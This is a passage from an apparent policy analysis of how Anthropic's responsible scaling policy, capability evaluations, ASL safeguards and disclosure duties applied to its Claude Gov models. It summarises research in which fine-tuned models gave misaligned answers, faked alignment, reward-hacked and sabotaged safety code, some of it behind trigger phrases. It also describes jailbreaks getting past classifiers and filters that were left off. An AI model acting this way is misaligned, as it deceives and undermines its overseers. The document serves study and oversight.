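| Modest fine-tune, finished quickly | 52 | 1.3x | 2 | No |
| Same fine-tune, finished later | 52 | 1.3x | 7 | Yes |
| Heavy additional training | 61 | 4.6x | 4 | Yes |

The example may even be too strict. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage of training, and a fine-tuned variant has the same pretraining as its parent. On this reading, the variant's effective compute would not change, so only the six-month trigger could apply.

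That trigger is hard to apply to a government variant because Anthropic compares each model with the last one it evaluated in full, which may not be the variant's parent. If Anthropic has since evaluated a stronger public model, a variant of the older model is unlikely to be notably more capable than the newer one. A company that releases public models every few months could therefore keep producing government variants without ever having to evaluate one in full. This is reasonable if the variant is simply a less capable version of a tested model, but less reasonable if it has learned something the tested model never did.

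Anthropic employees with security clearances fine-tuned Claude Sonnet for the classified environment before the company developed Claude Gov, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a commentary on the court case that paraphrases one of Thiyagu Ramasamy's sworn declarations. If Anthropic counted this earlier work, six months of improvements may have accumulated by March 2025. The dates of the work and Anthropic's way of counting are not public.

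### How Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities

In a full evaluation, Anthropic tries to find the most a determined attacker could get from a model. For the weapons threshold, it compares what people with a basic scientific education could achieve with the model to what they could have achieved with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge. Testers might ask one group of volunteers to plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help and another to plan it with a search engine, then have experts grade both sets of plans. For the AI research threshold, testers begin with software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours.

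In these tests, if a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the testers don't learn whether it could have. Anthropic also has to assume that attackers may jailbreak the model or steal its weights. Its testers therefore use "helpful-only" models, which have no harmlessness training, and at a minimum fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also consider what an attacker could add, such as expert prompts or further fine-tuning. For Claude Opus 4.6, a public model from early 2026, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots from different points in training, several snapshots with safety training, and the final release candidate.

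Anthropic has not always met its own standard. In October 2024, it acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these, a test can make a model look less capable than it is. The company thought a large underestimate was unlikely. The evaluations came before Claude Gov, but agencies were already using Claude models from that period.

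### Relaxed refusals and added knowledge

Relaxing a model's refusals does not necessarily make it more capable in this sense. Suppose a helpful-only version can correctly answer 40 of 100 dangerous questions, while the public version refuses 95 and answers 2 correctly. A government variant that refuses only half might answer 20 correctly. Its users would get ten times as many correct answers as the public version gives, but still fewer than testers got from the helpful-only version.

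Anthropic could therefore reasonably rely on an earlier evaluation of the parent model if it had only relaxed refusals, because that evaluation would already have measured what the model could do with almost no refusals. But relaxing refusals would affect how much of that ability users could reach without a jailbreak. Whether this is acceptable depends on who the users are and what other safeguards are in place.

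Anthropic advertised Claude Gov as better at interpreting cybersecurity data and at understanding intelligence and defense documents. If Anthropic achieved this by teaching the model to use what it already knew, a good evaluation of the parent model should have produced nearly the same result. If the training instead added new knowledge, for example through many new examples of network intrusions, Claude Gov may be able to do things that no version of the public model could. Intelligence reports on foreign weapons programs could also add knowledge relevant to the weapons threshold, though nothing public indicates that Anthropic trained Claude Gov on such reports.

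A gain of this kind could fail to set off the effective-compute trigger. Anthropic planned to calculate effective compute from a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science. In the worked example, the modest fine-tune raised the combined score by 2 points. If cybersecurity made up a tenth of that score, a 20-point jump in cybersecurity alone would also raise it by 2 points and leave the variant far below the trigger.

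Even if a full evaluation had found a jump in Claude Gov's cyber abilities, the RSP would not have required stronger safeguards, because its 2025 versions had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic placed "cyber operations" on a list of abilities that needed more investigation, and committed to testing for them either before or after deployment. Version 3.4 has no separate cyber threshold either. Yet by January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, and cybersecurity is probably the field in which Claude Gov was most likely to outperform its parent model.

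### The 2026 versions

Anthropic dropped the fourfold and six-month triggers in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and they appear only in the policy's changelog. Anthropic must now include capability and alignment evaluations in its risk reports for every model they cover, which means "all publicly deployed models" and some models that the company uses internally.

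Claude Gov does not fit either category well, because outside customers use it but the public cannot get it. The policy does not specify whether a model available only to selected agencies is "publicly deployed", and in ordinary English it would not be. When Anthropic released version 3.0, it wrote that the reports would quantify risk "across all our deployed models", which would include Claude Gov. But that was a one-sentence summary, and the policy's own wording should count for more.

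The current policy therefore appears to require less for Claude Gov than the 2025 versions did. Previously, Anthropic at least had to consider whether the model was notably more capable than one it had tested. Now it arguably has no duty under the RSP to evaluate the model. If the current policy does cover Claude Gov, Anthropic may analyze it together with similar models, provided it justifies the grouping.

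A threshold in version 3.4 of the policy is one sign that Anthropic expects government use to matter more. It covers misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly inside AI companies in the near term, but writes that it may later cover systems "deployed within government and other high-stakes settings". This version took effect in July 2026, sixteen months after the Pentagon began using Claude Gov. Evidently, Anthropic either did not think this use had reached the threshold or was not counting it.

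### "The same rigorous safety testing"

In its June 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that the Claude Gov models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". This could mean that Anthropic ran its full set of tests on the finished models, which may have been more than the RSP required. It could also mean that Claude Gov went through the same process as other models, which allows models closely related to one already tested to skip the full evaluation.

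Anthropic is vaguer in its March 2026 complaint. It describes the testing as rigorous and "consistent with Anthropic's commitment to responsible AI", but doesn't compare it with the testing of other models. The change may not mean anything, because the lawsuit did not depend on this point. The complaint uses the present tense, which suggests Anthropic also tests new versions of Claude Gov.

Neither document names the tests. They could have been searches for dangerous abilities, checks on how often the model refuses harmful requests, or both. Any refusal checks almost certainly differed from those for public models, because Claude Gov is supposed to answer some requests that the public Claude declines. If a test counted help with a Top Secret document as a failure, Claude Gov would fail even when it worked as intended. Anthropic must have either changed any such test or accepted results that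 it would not accept from a public model.

It is also unknown which version Anthropic tested. Tests of a helpful-only version of the parent model would be nearly as informative about dangerous abilities as tests of Claude Gov itself, unless the fine-tuning added knowledge, but refusals could only be tested on the finished model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Dario Amodei told the Pentagon in an email on January 15, 2026, that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its "understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes. This is some indirect evidence that Anthropic had studied the finished models, though he may have meant Claude in general.

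Anthropic gave no results with either statement and did not say who had reviewed them. Under the 2025 versions of the policy, a full evaluation produces a Capability Report, which goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Claude Gov did not trigger a full evaluation, there may have been no such report, and the board and the trust may never have considered the model separately. Anthropic also committed to hiring an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it had followed its procedures, but it is not known whether any reviewer looked at Claude Gov.

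The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model to see whether it is secure and does military work well. Nothing in the court's account suggests that the tests also cover whether Claude could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic may take outside findings into account under the RSP, but because it does not run or supervise these tests, it can't be sure of getting results detailed enough to use.

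Anthropic most likely ran its full evaluations on a public model closely related to Claude Gov, then ran a smaller set of tests on Claude Gov itself. That would make the June 2025 sentence defensible and would probably comply with the RSP, but a reader of the announcement could easily think Anthropic had done more.

### The Energy Department's evaluation in 2024

Anthropic wrote in its complaint that in 2024 it became the first leading AI company to work with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model "in a Top Secret classified environment". The complaint's only sentence on this evaluation does not name the model or describe the tests or results.

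The Department of Energy maintains America's nuclear weapons, so the testers may well have been checking whether Claude could reveal dangerous nuclear information. An AI company cannot test for this properly by itself, because only someone who knows the secret design of a weapon component can judge whether a model's description of it is right, and even writing down the question may reveal something classified. Government experts can ask such questions and grade the answers on a Top Secret system.

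The Energy Department's evaluation should not be treated as an evaluation of Claude Gov, even though both involved classified networks. It took place in 2024, before the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, and the complaint does not connect the two. The testing happened in a secure environment, whereas Claude Gov was built for daily use in such environments. A test of nuclear knowledge would also reveal little about how a model behaves when an analyst gives it intercepted messages, or about what changes when Anthropic relaxes the model's refusals.

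The episode does show that an outside evaluation is possible despite secrecy. The government has suitable computers and experts with security clearances, and Anthropic has worked with those experts before. They could test Claude Gov in the same way and report a short, unclassified conclusion.

### Whether alignment results carry over

Unlike tests for dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model can do, alignment tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives users or sabotages their work when it has the chance. The 2025 versions of the RSP did not require alignment tests for most models. Anthropic had to make a case about misaligned goals only for models that crossed the researcher threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but it found the possibility increasingly hard to rule out and published a report on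 the risk of sabotage anyway.

A fine-tuned variant probably keeps most of its parent's abilities, so the parent's capability test results carry over fairly well. Alignment results carry over less reliably, because a small amount of training can change a model's behavior in areas the training didn't cover.

Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with programming and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions.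 The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

In the same study, a model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class learned to write the same flawed code but almost never gave misaligned answers. Another model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, refused less often but showed much less of the broader misalignment. Both findings are fairly reassuring about Claude Gov, since Anthropic trained it to help authorized users openly, not to trick them.

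The researchers also trained some models to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. These models gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise. Claude Gov has presumably learned to respond differently to prompts with classified markings. If the training had unwanted side effects, they might appear mainly in responses to those prompts, and tests written for public models would be unlikely to find them.

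Anthropic researchers found a related problem later that year. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the environments Anthropic uses to train Claude. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

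Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehavior, even though the model still cheated. Like the result with the computer security class, this suggests that how a developer presents a behavior in training affects what else the model learns from it. Anthropic has not described how it presented military and intelligence work to Claude Gov.

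None of these experiments tested Claude Gov. The researchers also chose training data that was likely to cause misbehavior, so their percentages do not predict how often a carefully made government model would misbehave. But the experiments give good reason not to assume that a variant is as well aligned as the model it was built from. Anthropic would need to test the finished Claude Gov, both in conversation and as an agent, on realistic documents with classified markings. It could do much of this on its own computers with invented documents before delivering the model.

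## Whether AI Safety Level safeguards applied

### The ASL-2 limit on the exceptions

When Anthropic disclosed its contractual exceptions in June 2024, it said they applied "at present" only to models at ASL-2. Every Claude model was at ASL-2 at the time, so the limit excluded none of them. But if Anthropic built a model dangerous enough to require ASL-3 and didn't change the limit, an intelligence agency would have to use the new model under the ordinary Usage Policy or keep an older one for foreign intelligence analysis.

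A limit like this makes sense as a precaution, because a less capable model reduces the damage if Anthropic misjudges an agency or someone inside the agency abuses the wider permissions. But Anthropic said the limit applied "at present," so it could raise the limit later, and it did not promise to tell anyone if it did.

The sentence became harder to interpret in October 2024, when version 2.0 of the RSP redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards. In June, "ASL-2" had described the model itself, so the sentence limited how dangerous a model could be. Under the new definition, it would allow exceptions for models with weaker safeguards but not for those with stronger ones, which Anthropic is very unlikely to have intended. The sensible reading is still the original one, that the exceptions covered only models that needed no more than ASL-2 safeguards.

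Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model needed the standard, but could no longer rule this out. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, did not come close to the threshold. Anthropic could therefore announce Claude Gov a few weeks later without breaking its own limit if it had built the models from Sonnet 4 or an older model, but it did not name the base model.

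Anthropic is not known to have publicly announced lifting the limit. The tailoring clause in the current Usage Policy requires only that the "applicable safeguards" be adequate and does not mention ASLs, but this is weak evidence of a change because the clause did not mention ASLs in June 2024 either.

Anthropic may have dropped the limit privately, perhaps when it wrote the government addendum. It may have kept the limit and built every version of Claude Gov from an ASL-2 model. Or it may never have applied the limit to Claude Gov, since the 2024 announcement concerned ordinary Claude models. Keeping the limit would have become more awkward each year. AWS (2026) reports that by June 2026 even agencies doing unclassified work could use Claude Opus 4.8 in GovCloud, which had offered them Claude 3 models two years earlier. The Pentagon would probably not have accepted much older models for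 its most sensitive work. The limit has probably lapsed, but this is a guess based on what the customers wanted.

### Whether Claude Gov met even the ASL-2 standard

In the post announcing ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that until then it had deployed all its models under the ASL-2 standard. The Pentagon had by then been using Claude Gov for about two months. Taken literally, the statement covers Claude Gov too, although Anthropic may have meant only its public models.

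The deployment half of ASL-2 calls for training a model to refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic gave the example of dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Gov could well meet this requirement, because the known changes to its refusals concern classified documents and military work, and an intelligence agency does not need a model that helps beginners produce biological weapons such as anthrax.

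The standard also requires automated detection and enforcement of the Usage Policy, which Anthropic cannot provide on a classified network. The policy must at least restrict uses that could cause "direct and severe harm to individuals". This requirement fits badly with a government addendum that allows operational planning for frontline troops, since much of that planning is meant to cause such harm. Anthropic could reply that "restrict" does not mean "forbid", and that limiting such work to selected agencies acting within the law is a restriction. That is reasonable, but it relies on the contract to limit use, as detection and enforcement do elsewhere.

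Users must also have a clearly marked way to report harmful answers from within the product. On an isolated network, those reports would have to go to the operator or the agency first. Anthropic receives feedback from the Pentagon, but it is not known whether individual analysts can send any.

The ASL-2 standard, unlike ASL-3, has no special provision for trusted customers or for models running on a partner's systems, so Anthropic could not have cited one if Claude Gov fell short of the standard.

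### What ASL-3 added against misuse

According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic designed the ASL-3 deployment safeguards to guard against someone with a basic scientific education who wants to make a weapon and needs help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. Trained refusals would not stop this person for long, because anyone could find jailbreaks online that defeated the refusals of most models. The most dangerous are "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question in a field without making the answers much worse.

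The main new defense was a set of real-time classifiers. To build them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into three types: forbidden, clearly acceptable, and possibly acceptable but close to the threat. It had a model write sample conversations of each type, then trained the classifiers to block only the forbidden type. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the RSP threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

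Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifiers, trained to block questions about chemical weapons, in a public challenge. Of the 339 people who got past it on the first question, only four got past it on all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. The classifiers in the product were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to get past.

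In another trial, 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology tried to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had a protected model and a jailbreak that an expert had found. The last group did no better than the group with only the internet, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. The groups were small and the trial tested only one jailbreak, but the result suggests that the classifiers can remain useful after someone has partly defeated them.

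This matters for Claude Gov because a network without classifiers relies on the model's refusals, and a cleared employee can use a well-known jailbreak as easily as anyone else.

Several slower safeguards support the classifiers on the public service. Anthropic reviews stored conversations and pays people who report universal jailbreaks between $1,500 and $26,000. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

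When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it has a model write many variations on the attack and retrains the classifiers on them. In one test this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. On one dataset, the retrained version also blocked 21.5% of harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%.

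With these measures, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. That estimate depends on quick repairs. On a network where the customer must approve each new component, a classifier could remain vulnerable to a jailbreak for months after Anthropic had fixed the problem elsewhere, though far fewer people would be trying it.

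### What ASL-3 added against theft

The security half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights. In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 new controls. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic also began limiting how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, this limit would make them slow to copy and a thief more likely to get caught.

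A classified network may be more secure than this in some respects. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to move its weights to air-gapped networks, and it limited outbound traffic partly to prepare for that. The Pentagon's copies of Claude are already on such networks.

But the likely attackers of an American military network are foreign intelligence services. The ASL-3 standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted campaigns by states. It excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically, because the models were not expected to help such programs much. In May 2025, Anthropic also widened the exclusion for insiders to include all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a foreign state. Meeting ASL-3 on a military network would therefore not show that the model weights were safe there. Their safety depends on the government's own defenses,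 which were designed with foreign intelligence services in mind.

When a partner hosts a model, ASL-3 requires Anthropic to document how the model will meet the standard's security and misuse requirements. Anthropic wrote that partners must have equivalent security controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. Palantir and Amazon would need these controls if they hosted an ASL-3 version of Claude Gov. Anthropic wrote in the safeguards report that it had internally documented its compliance with the misuse requirements but would not share the details for confidentiality reasons.

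Anthropic wrote publicly that its real-time classifiers were "consistent across environments" and that it had offline monitoring and rapid response in all of them, with some technical differences. That is hard to reconcile with its later statement to the courts that it could not operate or read any classifiers on the Pentagon's networks. Both statements can be true if no classified network had an ASL-3 model in May 2025. If Anthropic put one on such a network afterward, the earlier description no longer applied to every deployment.

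### The safeguards on a classified network

The table compares the main ASL-3 safeguards on the public service with what could exist on a classified network. The last column covers only public evidence about the classified network.

| Safeguard | Public service | Possible on a classified network? | Who would run it | Documented there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Block help with biological weapons | Yes, installed beside the model | Platform operator or agency | No; the known tool scores prompts but cannot block them |
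| Access controls | Anthropic vets organizations before exempting them from classifiers | Yes | Anthropic selects agencies; agencies admit users | Partly; only users in classified environments can have Claude Gov |
| Later review of traffic | Stronger models search stored conversations | Yes, with cleared reviewers | Operator or agency | Partly; the tool records scores, but nothing shows who reviews them |
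| Rapid response | Anthropic adjusts classifiers, often within 10 days | Yes, but more slowly | Anthropic prepares updates; the customer approves them | No |
| Rewards for reported flaws | Up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak | Not for outsiders, though findings from public models could help | Anthropic outside; government testers inside | No |
| Two-person approval for access to weights | Applies to Anthropic's employees | Yes | Operator | No; Anthropic states only a general rule for hosting partners |
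| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down any copying of weights | Yes; an air gap is stricter | Operator | Yes, for the air gap |
| Security audits | Outside experts test Anthropic's defenses | Yes, with cleared auditors | Government or a cleared firm | Partly; the government accredits the hosting, not compliance with ASL-3 |

Nearly all of these safeguards could work without an internet connection, but somebody other than Anthropic would have to run them. The security safeguards are the best documented because governments already require similar protections for secret data, while they have no tradition of filtering an AI model's output to their own staff.

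A blocking classifier is the most important missing item. Anthropic could deliver one with the model without seeing any traffic. The Pentagon might object to a filter that could interrupt its work, especially after accusing the company of wanting a veto. But a filter aimed only at biological weapons would affect very few military users, and Anthropic could let the agency control exemptions.

Anthropic has left a large channel without these filters before, even where secrecy rules were not an obstacle. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company's August 2026 risk report disclosed an 11-month gap. The traffic came from contractors who give human feedback on the models, not from defense contractors. Anthropic also lowered the verdict from its February report. The case did not involve Claude Gov, but it is a reason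 not to assume that a safeguard on the public channel covers every other channel.

### The trusted-user provision

ASL-3 allowed safeguards to differ between customers. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic could share a version of a model with reduced safeguards with "trusted users" if it set criteria for when such sharing was appropriate and showed that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". For these controls, the policy suggested a combination of vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and plans for responding to incidents.

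In October 2024, Anthropic outlined a plan to examine how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its intended use would be. This vetting would serve as a "compensating control" for weaker safeguards. By May 2025, the company had a working system that checked that an organization was legitimate, had basic security and had complied with the Usage Policy in the past. Approved organizations could be exempted from certain classifier actions, but Anthropic continued to monitor their use and could switch the classifiers back on.

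This provision looks like the natural basis for an ASL-3 version of Claude Gov. An intelligence agency is a legitimate organization, and its security is far better than basic. Its staff have clearances, and on an air-gapped network a stolen access key would be useless to an outsider. Anthropic thought somebody might exploit an exemption either by stealing a key or by winning approval as a trusted customer.

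The remaining conditions are harder to meet on a network that Anthropic cannot reach, because it cannot easily check an agency's record of compliance, monitor the exempted users or turn the classifiers back on. Its argument that abuse of exemptions was unlikely relied partly on that monitoring. The policy did not require Anthropic to do the monitoring itself, so the agency or its contractor could do it instead. But Anthropic would then have to show that their monitoring was good enough without seeing the results.

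Anthropic has not publicly said that it relies on this provision for Claude Gov. It would have needed to only if a Claude Gov model was above the ASL-3 threshold, in which case the company should have an internal record of its reasoning. In the safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that the Responsible Scaling Officer would review the safeguards before the company put an existing model on a new "product surface" or offered access that made safeguards harder to enforce. A classified network that Anthropic cannot reach fits that description well.

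### Protection from outsiders and misuse by the agency

The best argument for lighter safeguards is that ASL-3 addresses a danger that hardly exists on a classified network. Anthropic was worried about a large number of anonymous people, a few of whom might want to build a weapon. When it narrowed the insider rules in May 2025, it explained that its weapons scenarios involved large numbers of users with access to unguarded models. Claude Gov's users are a few thousand identified and cleared officials, and they work on computers that may log what they do.

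Filters can also do harm by blocking questions about pathogens that a government scientist has to ask when working on defenses against biological attack. A scientist using the public service could apply to Anthropic for an exemption, but on a secret program, even explaining the reason for the request might reveal classified information.

An insider with a security clearance could still be dangerous, however. An official who planned an attack would have access to a model with relaxed refusals and perhaps no classifier, and the main obstacle would be the risk of discovery. The danger is small, but a filter could reduce it with little inconvenience to most users.

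The larger objection is that vetting employees doesn't prevent the agency itself from giving harmful orders. If an agency decides to use Claude for something dangerous, its cleared staff and secure network help it do so without interference. The trusted-user provision is a test of whether an organization's people and systems are secure, and it depends on the assumption that the organization itself has good intentions. That assumption is fair for most private laboratories, because the government can investigate them, but nobody outside an intelligence agency has the same ability to check what it does.

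Anthropic has recognized that states can be a source of catastrophic risk. Version 2.1 of the RSP added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs. In version 3.4, Anthropic goes further and recommends that developers of AI that can automate research show that even users "backed by top-tier states" will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The United States is such a state, and the wording does not exempt it. But this is only an industry-wide recommendation, and it applies at a very high level of capability.

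Even full ASL-3 protection would not have resolved the dispute with the Pentagon. The classifiers detect help with biological weapons, so they would not block the model's use for mass surveillance or missile targeting.

### How the 2026 revision changed these duties

Version 3.0 of the RSP replaced the detailed ASL standards in February 2026, although Anthropic's risk report that month still used the ASL-2 and ASL-3 labels for existing protections. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. These include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, access controls for trusted users with exemptions, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic may change the details as long as the measures do not become weaker.

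The new wording does not exempt government models, so a Claude Gov model with these abilities would seem to fall under it. But Anthropic describes this part of the policy as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, mostly in risk reports, and those reports may not have to cover Claude Gov.

Two requirements that mattered for Claude Gov have been dropped. Anthropic no longer has to show that substitute controls for trusted users give equivalent assurance, or document how each model meets the standard on a partner's systems. Version 3.4 mentions exemptions for trusted users but sets no test for them. The weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. The 2025 version also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, in which some national security customers have extensive expertise.

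In return, Anthropic took on more reporting. It must follow the safeguards it describes in its risk reports or record noteworthy departures, as it did with the contractor traffic. GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still relies largely on self-reporting. This seems a reasonable exchange for public models, because outsiders can test many of their safeguards. The exchange is worse for Claude Gov, because the precise duties are gone, the reports may not cover it, and outsiders cannot test it.

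The public safeguards have kept improving. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met its goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that works at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. It had compared the two on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. A classifier on an isolated network would benefit only if Anthropic sent an updated version and the customer installed it.

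### Mythos 5.2 for verified defenders

In November 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to government security teams in AWS GovCloud, an example of how it can publicly adjust safeguards for such customers. An account's owner or administrator applies through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is also open to customers outside government. US citizens operate the infrastructure, and approved customers can use Mythos there for work subject to US arms export rules.

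Safeguards need adjusting for security work because defenders and criminals often ask for the same thing. A defender may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and the public models' real-time safeguards may block the request. The Usage Policy lists the Cyber Verification Program as a way to get "adjusted safeguards" for such work.

Anthropic had widened access to Mythos in steps, starting in April 2026 with a small group of organizations under a program called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them repair important software before attackers had similar models. By July, some of those organizations had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says that Anthropic was developing new classifiers and other safeguards so that it could admit more users.

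The verification program relaxes Claude's filters but doesn't change the rules for using it, so a verified team may still test only systems that it owns or has permission to test. The 2024 exceptions, by contrast, changed what an agency was allowed to do with Claude, without necessarily changing the model or its filters. A military unit that wanted to break into a foreign network would need a contractual exception as well as verification.

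The adjustment also appears to be limited to one field. Anthropic has a separate verification program for the life sciences, which suggests that a team approved for cybersecurity is not automatically exempt from the filters on biological weapons. Claude Gov could similarly have fewer obstacles to military and intelligence work and still have a working classifier for biological weapons, but Anthropic has not said that it does.

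## What was disclosed about the government models

Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly which ASL applies to Claude Gov or whether the models ever had a full evaluation, though it could do so in a sentence. Whether this omission broke a promise depends on the RSP's disclosure rules, which changed in February 2026.

### What Anthropic promised to publish in 2025

Anthropic's disclosure rules stayed the same from October 2024 until February 2026, so they applied to the Pentagon's first use of Claude Gov and to its public announcement. Anthropic promised to release key information about how it evaluates and deploys its models, without sensitive details. This included summaries of its Capability Reports, which cover what a model can do, and its Safeguards Reports, which cover the protections around it. The summaries were due "when we deploy a model".

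Anthropic probably owed the public no summary for Claude Gov. In a footnote, the company wrote that if it went ahead with "limited deployments" instead of a public one, it would "likely instead share evaluation details with a relevant U.S. Government entity", and Claude Gov is a limited deployment. Without the footnote, the promise's wording would cover Claude Gov, because the RSP's deployment standards apply to use by customers and by Anthropic's own employees, and the company wrote in June 2025 that agencies had "already deployed" the models.

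The footnote makes more sense when the customers are private companies, because a government body can then examine a model that the public cannot see. With Claude Gov, the government was also the buyer, and the policy does not specify which part of the government should get the results. If the results went to the Pentagon, the customer was the only outsider who had them. It is not known whether Anthropic shared any results. There may have been no Capability Report to summarize, because a variant close to a tested model did not need its own.

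Anthropic separately promised to notify the government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. This promise applied regardless of who could use the model, so it would have covered an ASL-3 version of Claude Gov. But the notice would have gone to officials, who had no obligation to publish it.

The ASL-2 standard also required a model card for "significant new models", covering their capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. It made no exception for models with few customers, but it did not define "significant". Anthropic could argue that a fine-tuned version of a model that already has a card is not new. That would be a good argument if Anthropic had only relaxed some refusals, but it is less convincing for models that the company advertised as better at languages, cybersecurity data and intelligence documents.

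Finally, Anthropic promised to publish information from time to time about possible breaches of the RSP. It did so in October 2024, admitting, among other things, that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. Since Anthropic reported a delay that short, it might be expected to report that the Claude Gov deployment fell short of ASL-2 if it had concluded so, but no such report appears to be public.

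### The rules since February 2026

Risk reports are now the main form of disclosure, but Anthropic may not have to cover Claude Gov in them because the model is neither publicly deployed nor internal. Anthropic can include other models voluntarily. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier. These rules may not cover Claude Gov either, for the same reason.

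Version 3.4 drops some earlier requirements, including the one that Anthropic notify the government about models that need stronger protection. It mentions system cards but does not promise one for each model. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell its board but only "may" tell the public.

Anthropic can redact a risk report to comply with national security restrictions or a contract. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. Anthropic would therefore have to tell readers if it redacted a page on Claude Gov, but this requirement would not apply if it left the model out of the report because it considered the model out of scope.

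| Duty | RSP versions | What triggers it | Does it cover Claude Gov? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of capability and safeguard findings | 2.0 to 2.2 | Deployment, narrowed by a footnote to public deployment | Probably not |
| Notice to the US government | 2.0 to 2.2 | A model's need for more than ASL-2 | Yes, if it needed ASL-3 |
| Model card | 2.0 to 2.2 | A "significant new model" | Arguable |
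| Information on possible breaches | 2.0 to 2.2 | Internal reports of noncompliance | Yes, if there were any |
| Regular risk reports | 3.0 onward | Public deployment, or riskier internal use | Probably not |
| Notice of each redaction | 3.4 | A redaction in a published risk report | Only if the report covers the model |

### What is public about Claude Gov

The June 2025 announcement is about 250 words long and ends with an email address for the sales team. Anthropic listed four improvements and some possible uses, and covered safety testing in half a sentence. It did not publish test results, state the models' AI Safety Level (ASL), or name the base model.

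Later company posts added only a few details, such as the cloud infrastructure that Claude Gov runs on. Anthropic has published much more about its other government products. *Claude for Government is now generally available* covers the application for unclassified work, and the November 2026 post on AWS GovCloud names the exact models on offer. A security team using one of those models can look up what Anthropic has published about it, but a Claude Gov user would first need to know which public model Claude Gov came from.

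Most of the rest came out in the lawsuit over the supply chain designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California based its description of Claude Gov's safeguards and the government addendum largely on a sworn declaration by Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. The lawsuit also revealed that the Pentagon had used the models since March 2025, that its terms eventually permitted offensive cyber operations, and that the monitoring tool on its networks cannot block prompts.

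Anthropic disclosed these facts to win a case, so the public record is detailed only on matters relevant to the case. The government had alleged that the company could sabotage its models, so the record includes pages of testimony on who can access a deployed model. Neither side argued about biological weapons. Anthropic's complaint contains just two sentences on tests for catastrophic risk, one about Claude Gov and one about the Energy Department's 2024 evaluation.

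### Comparison with Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview

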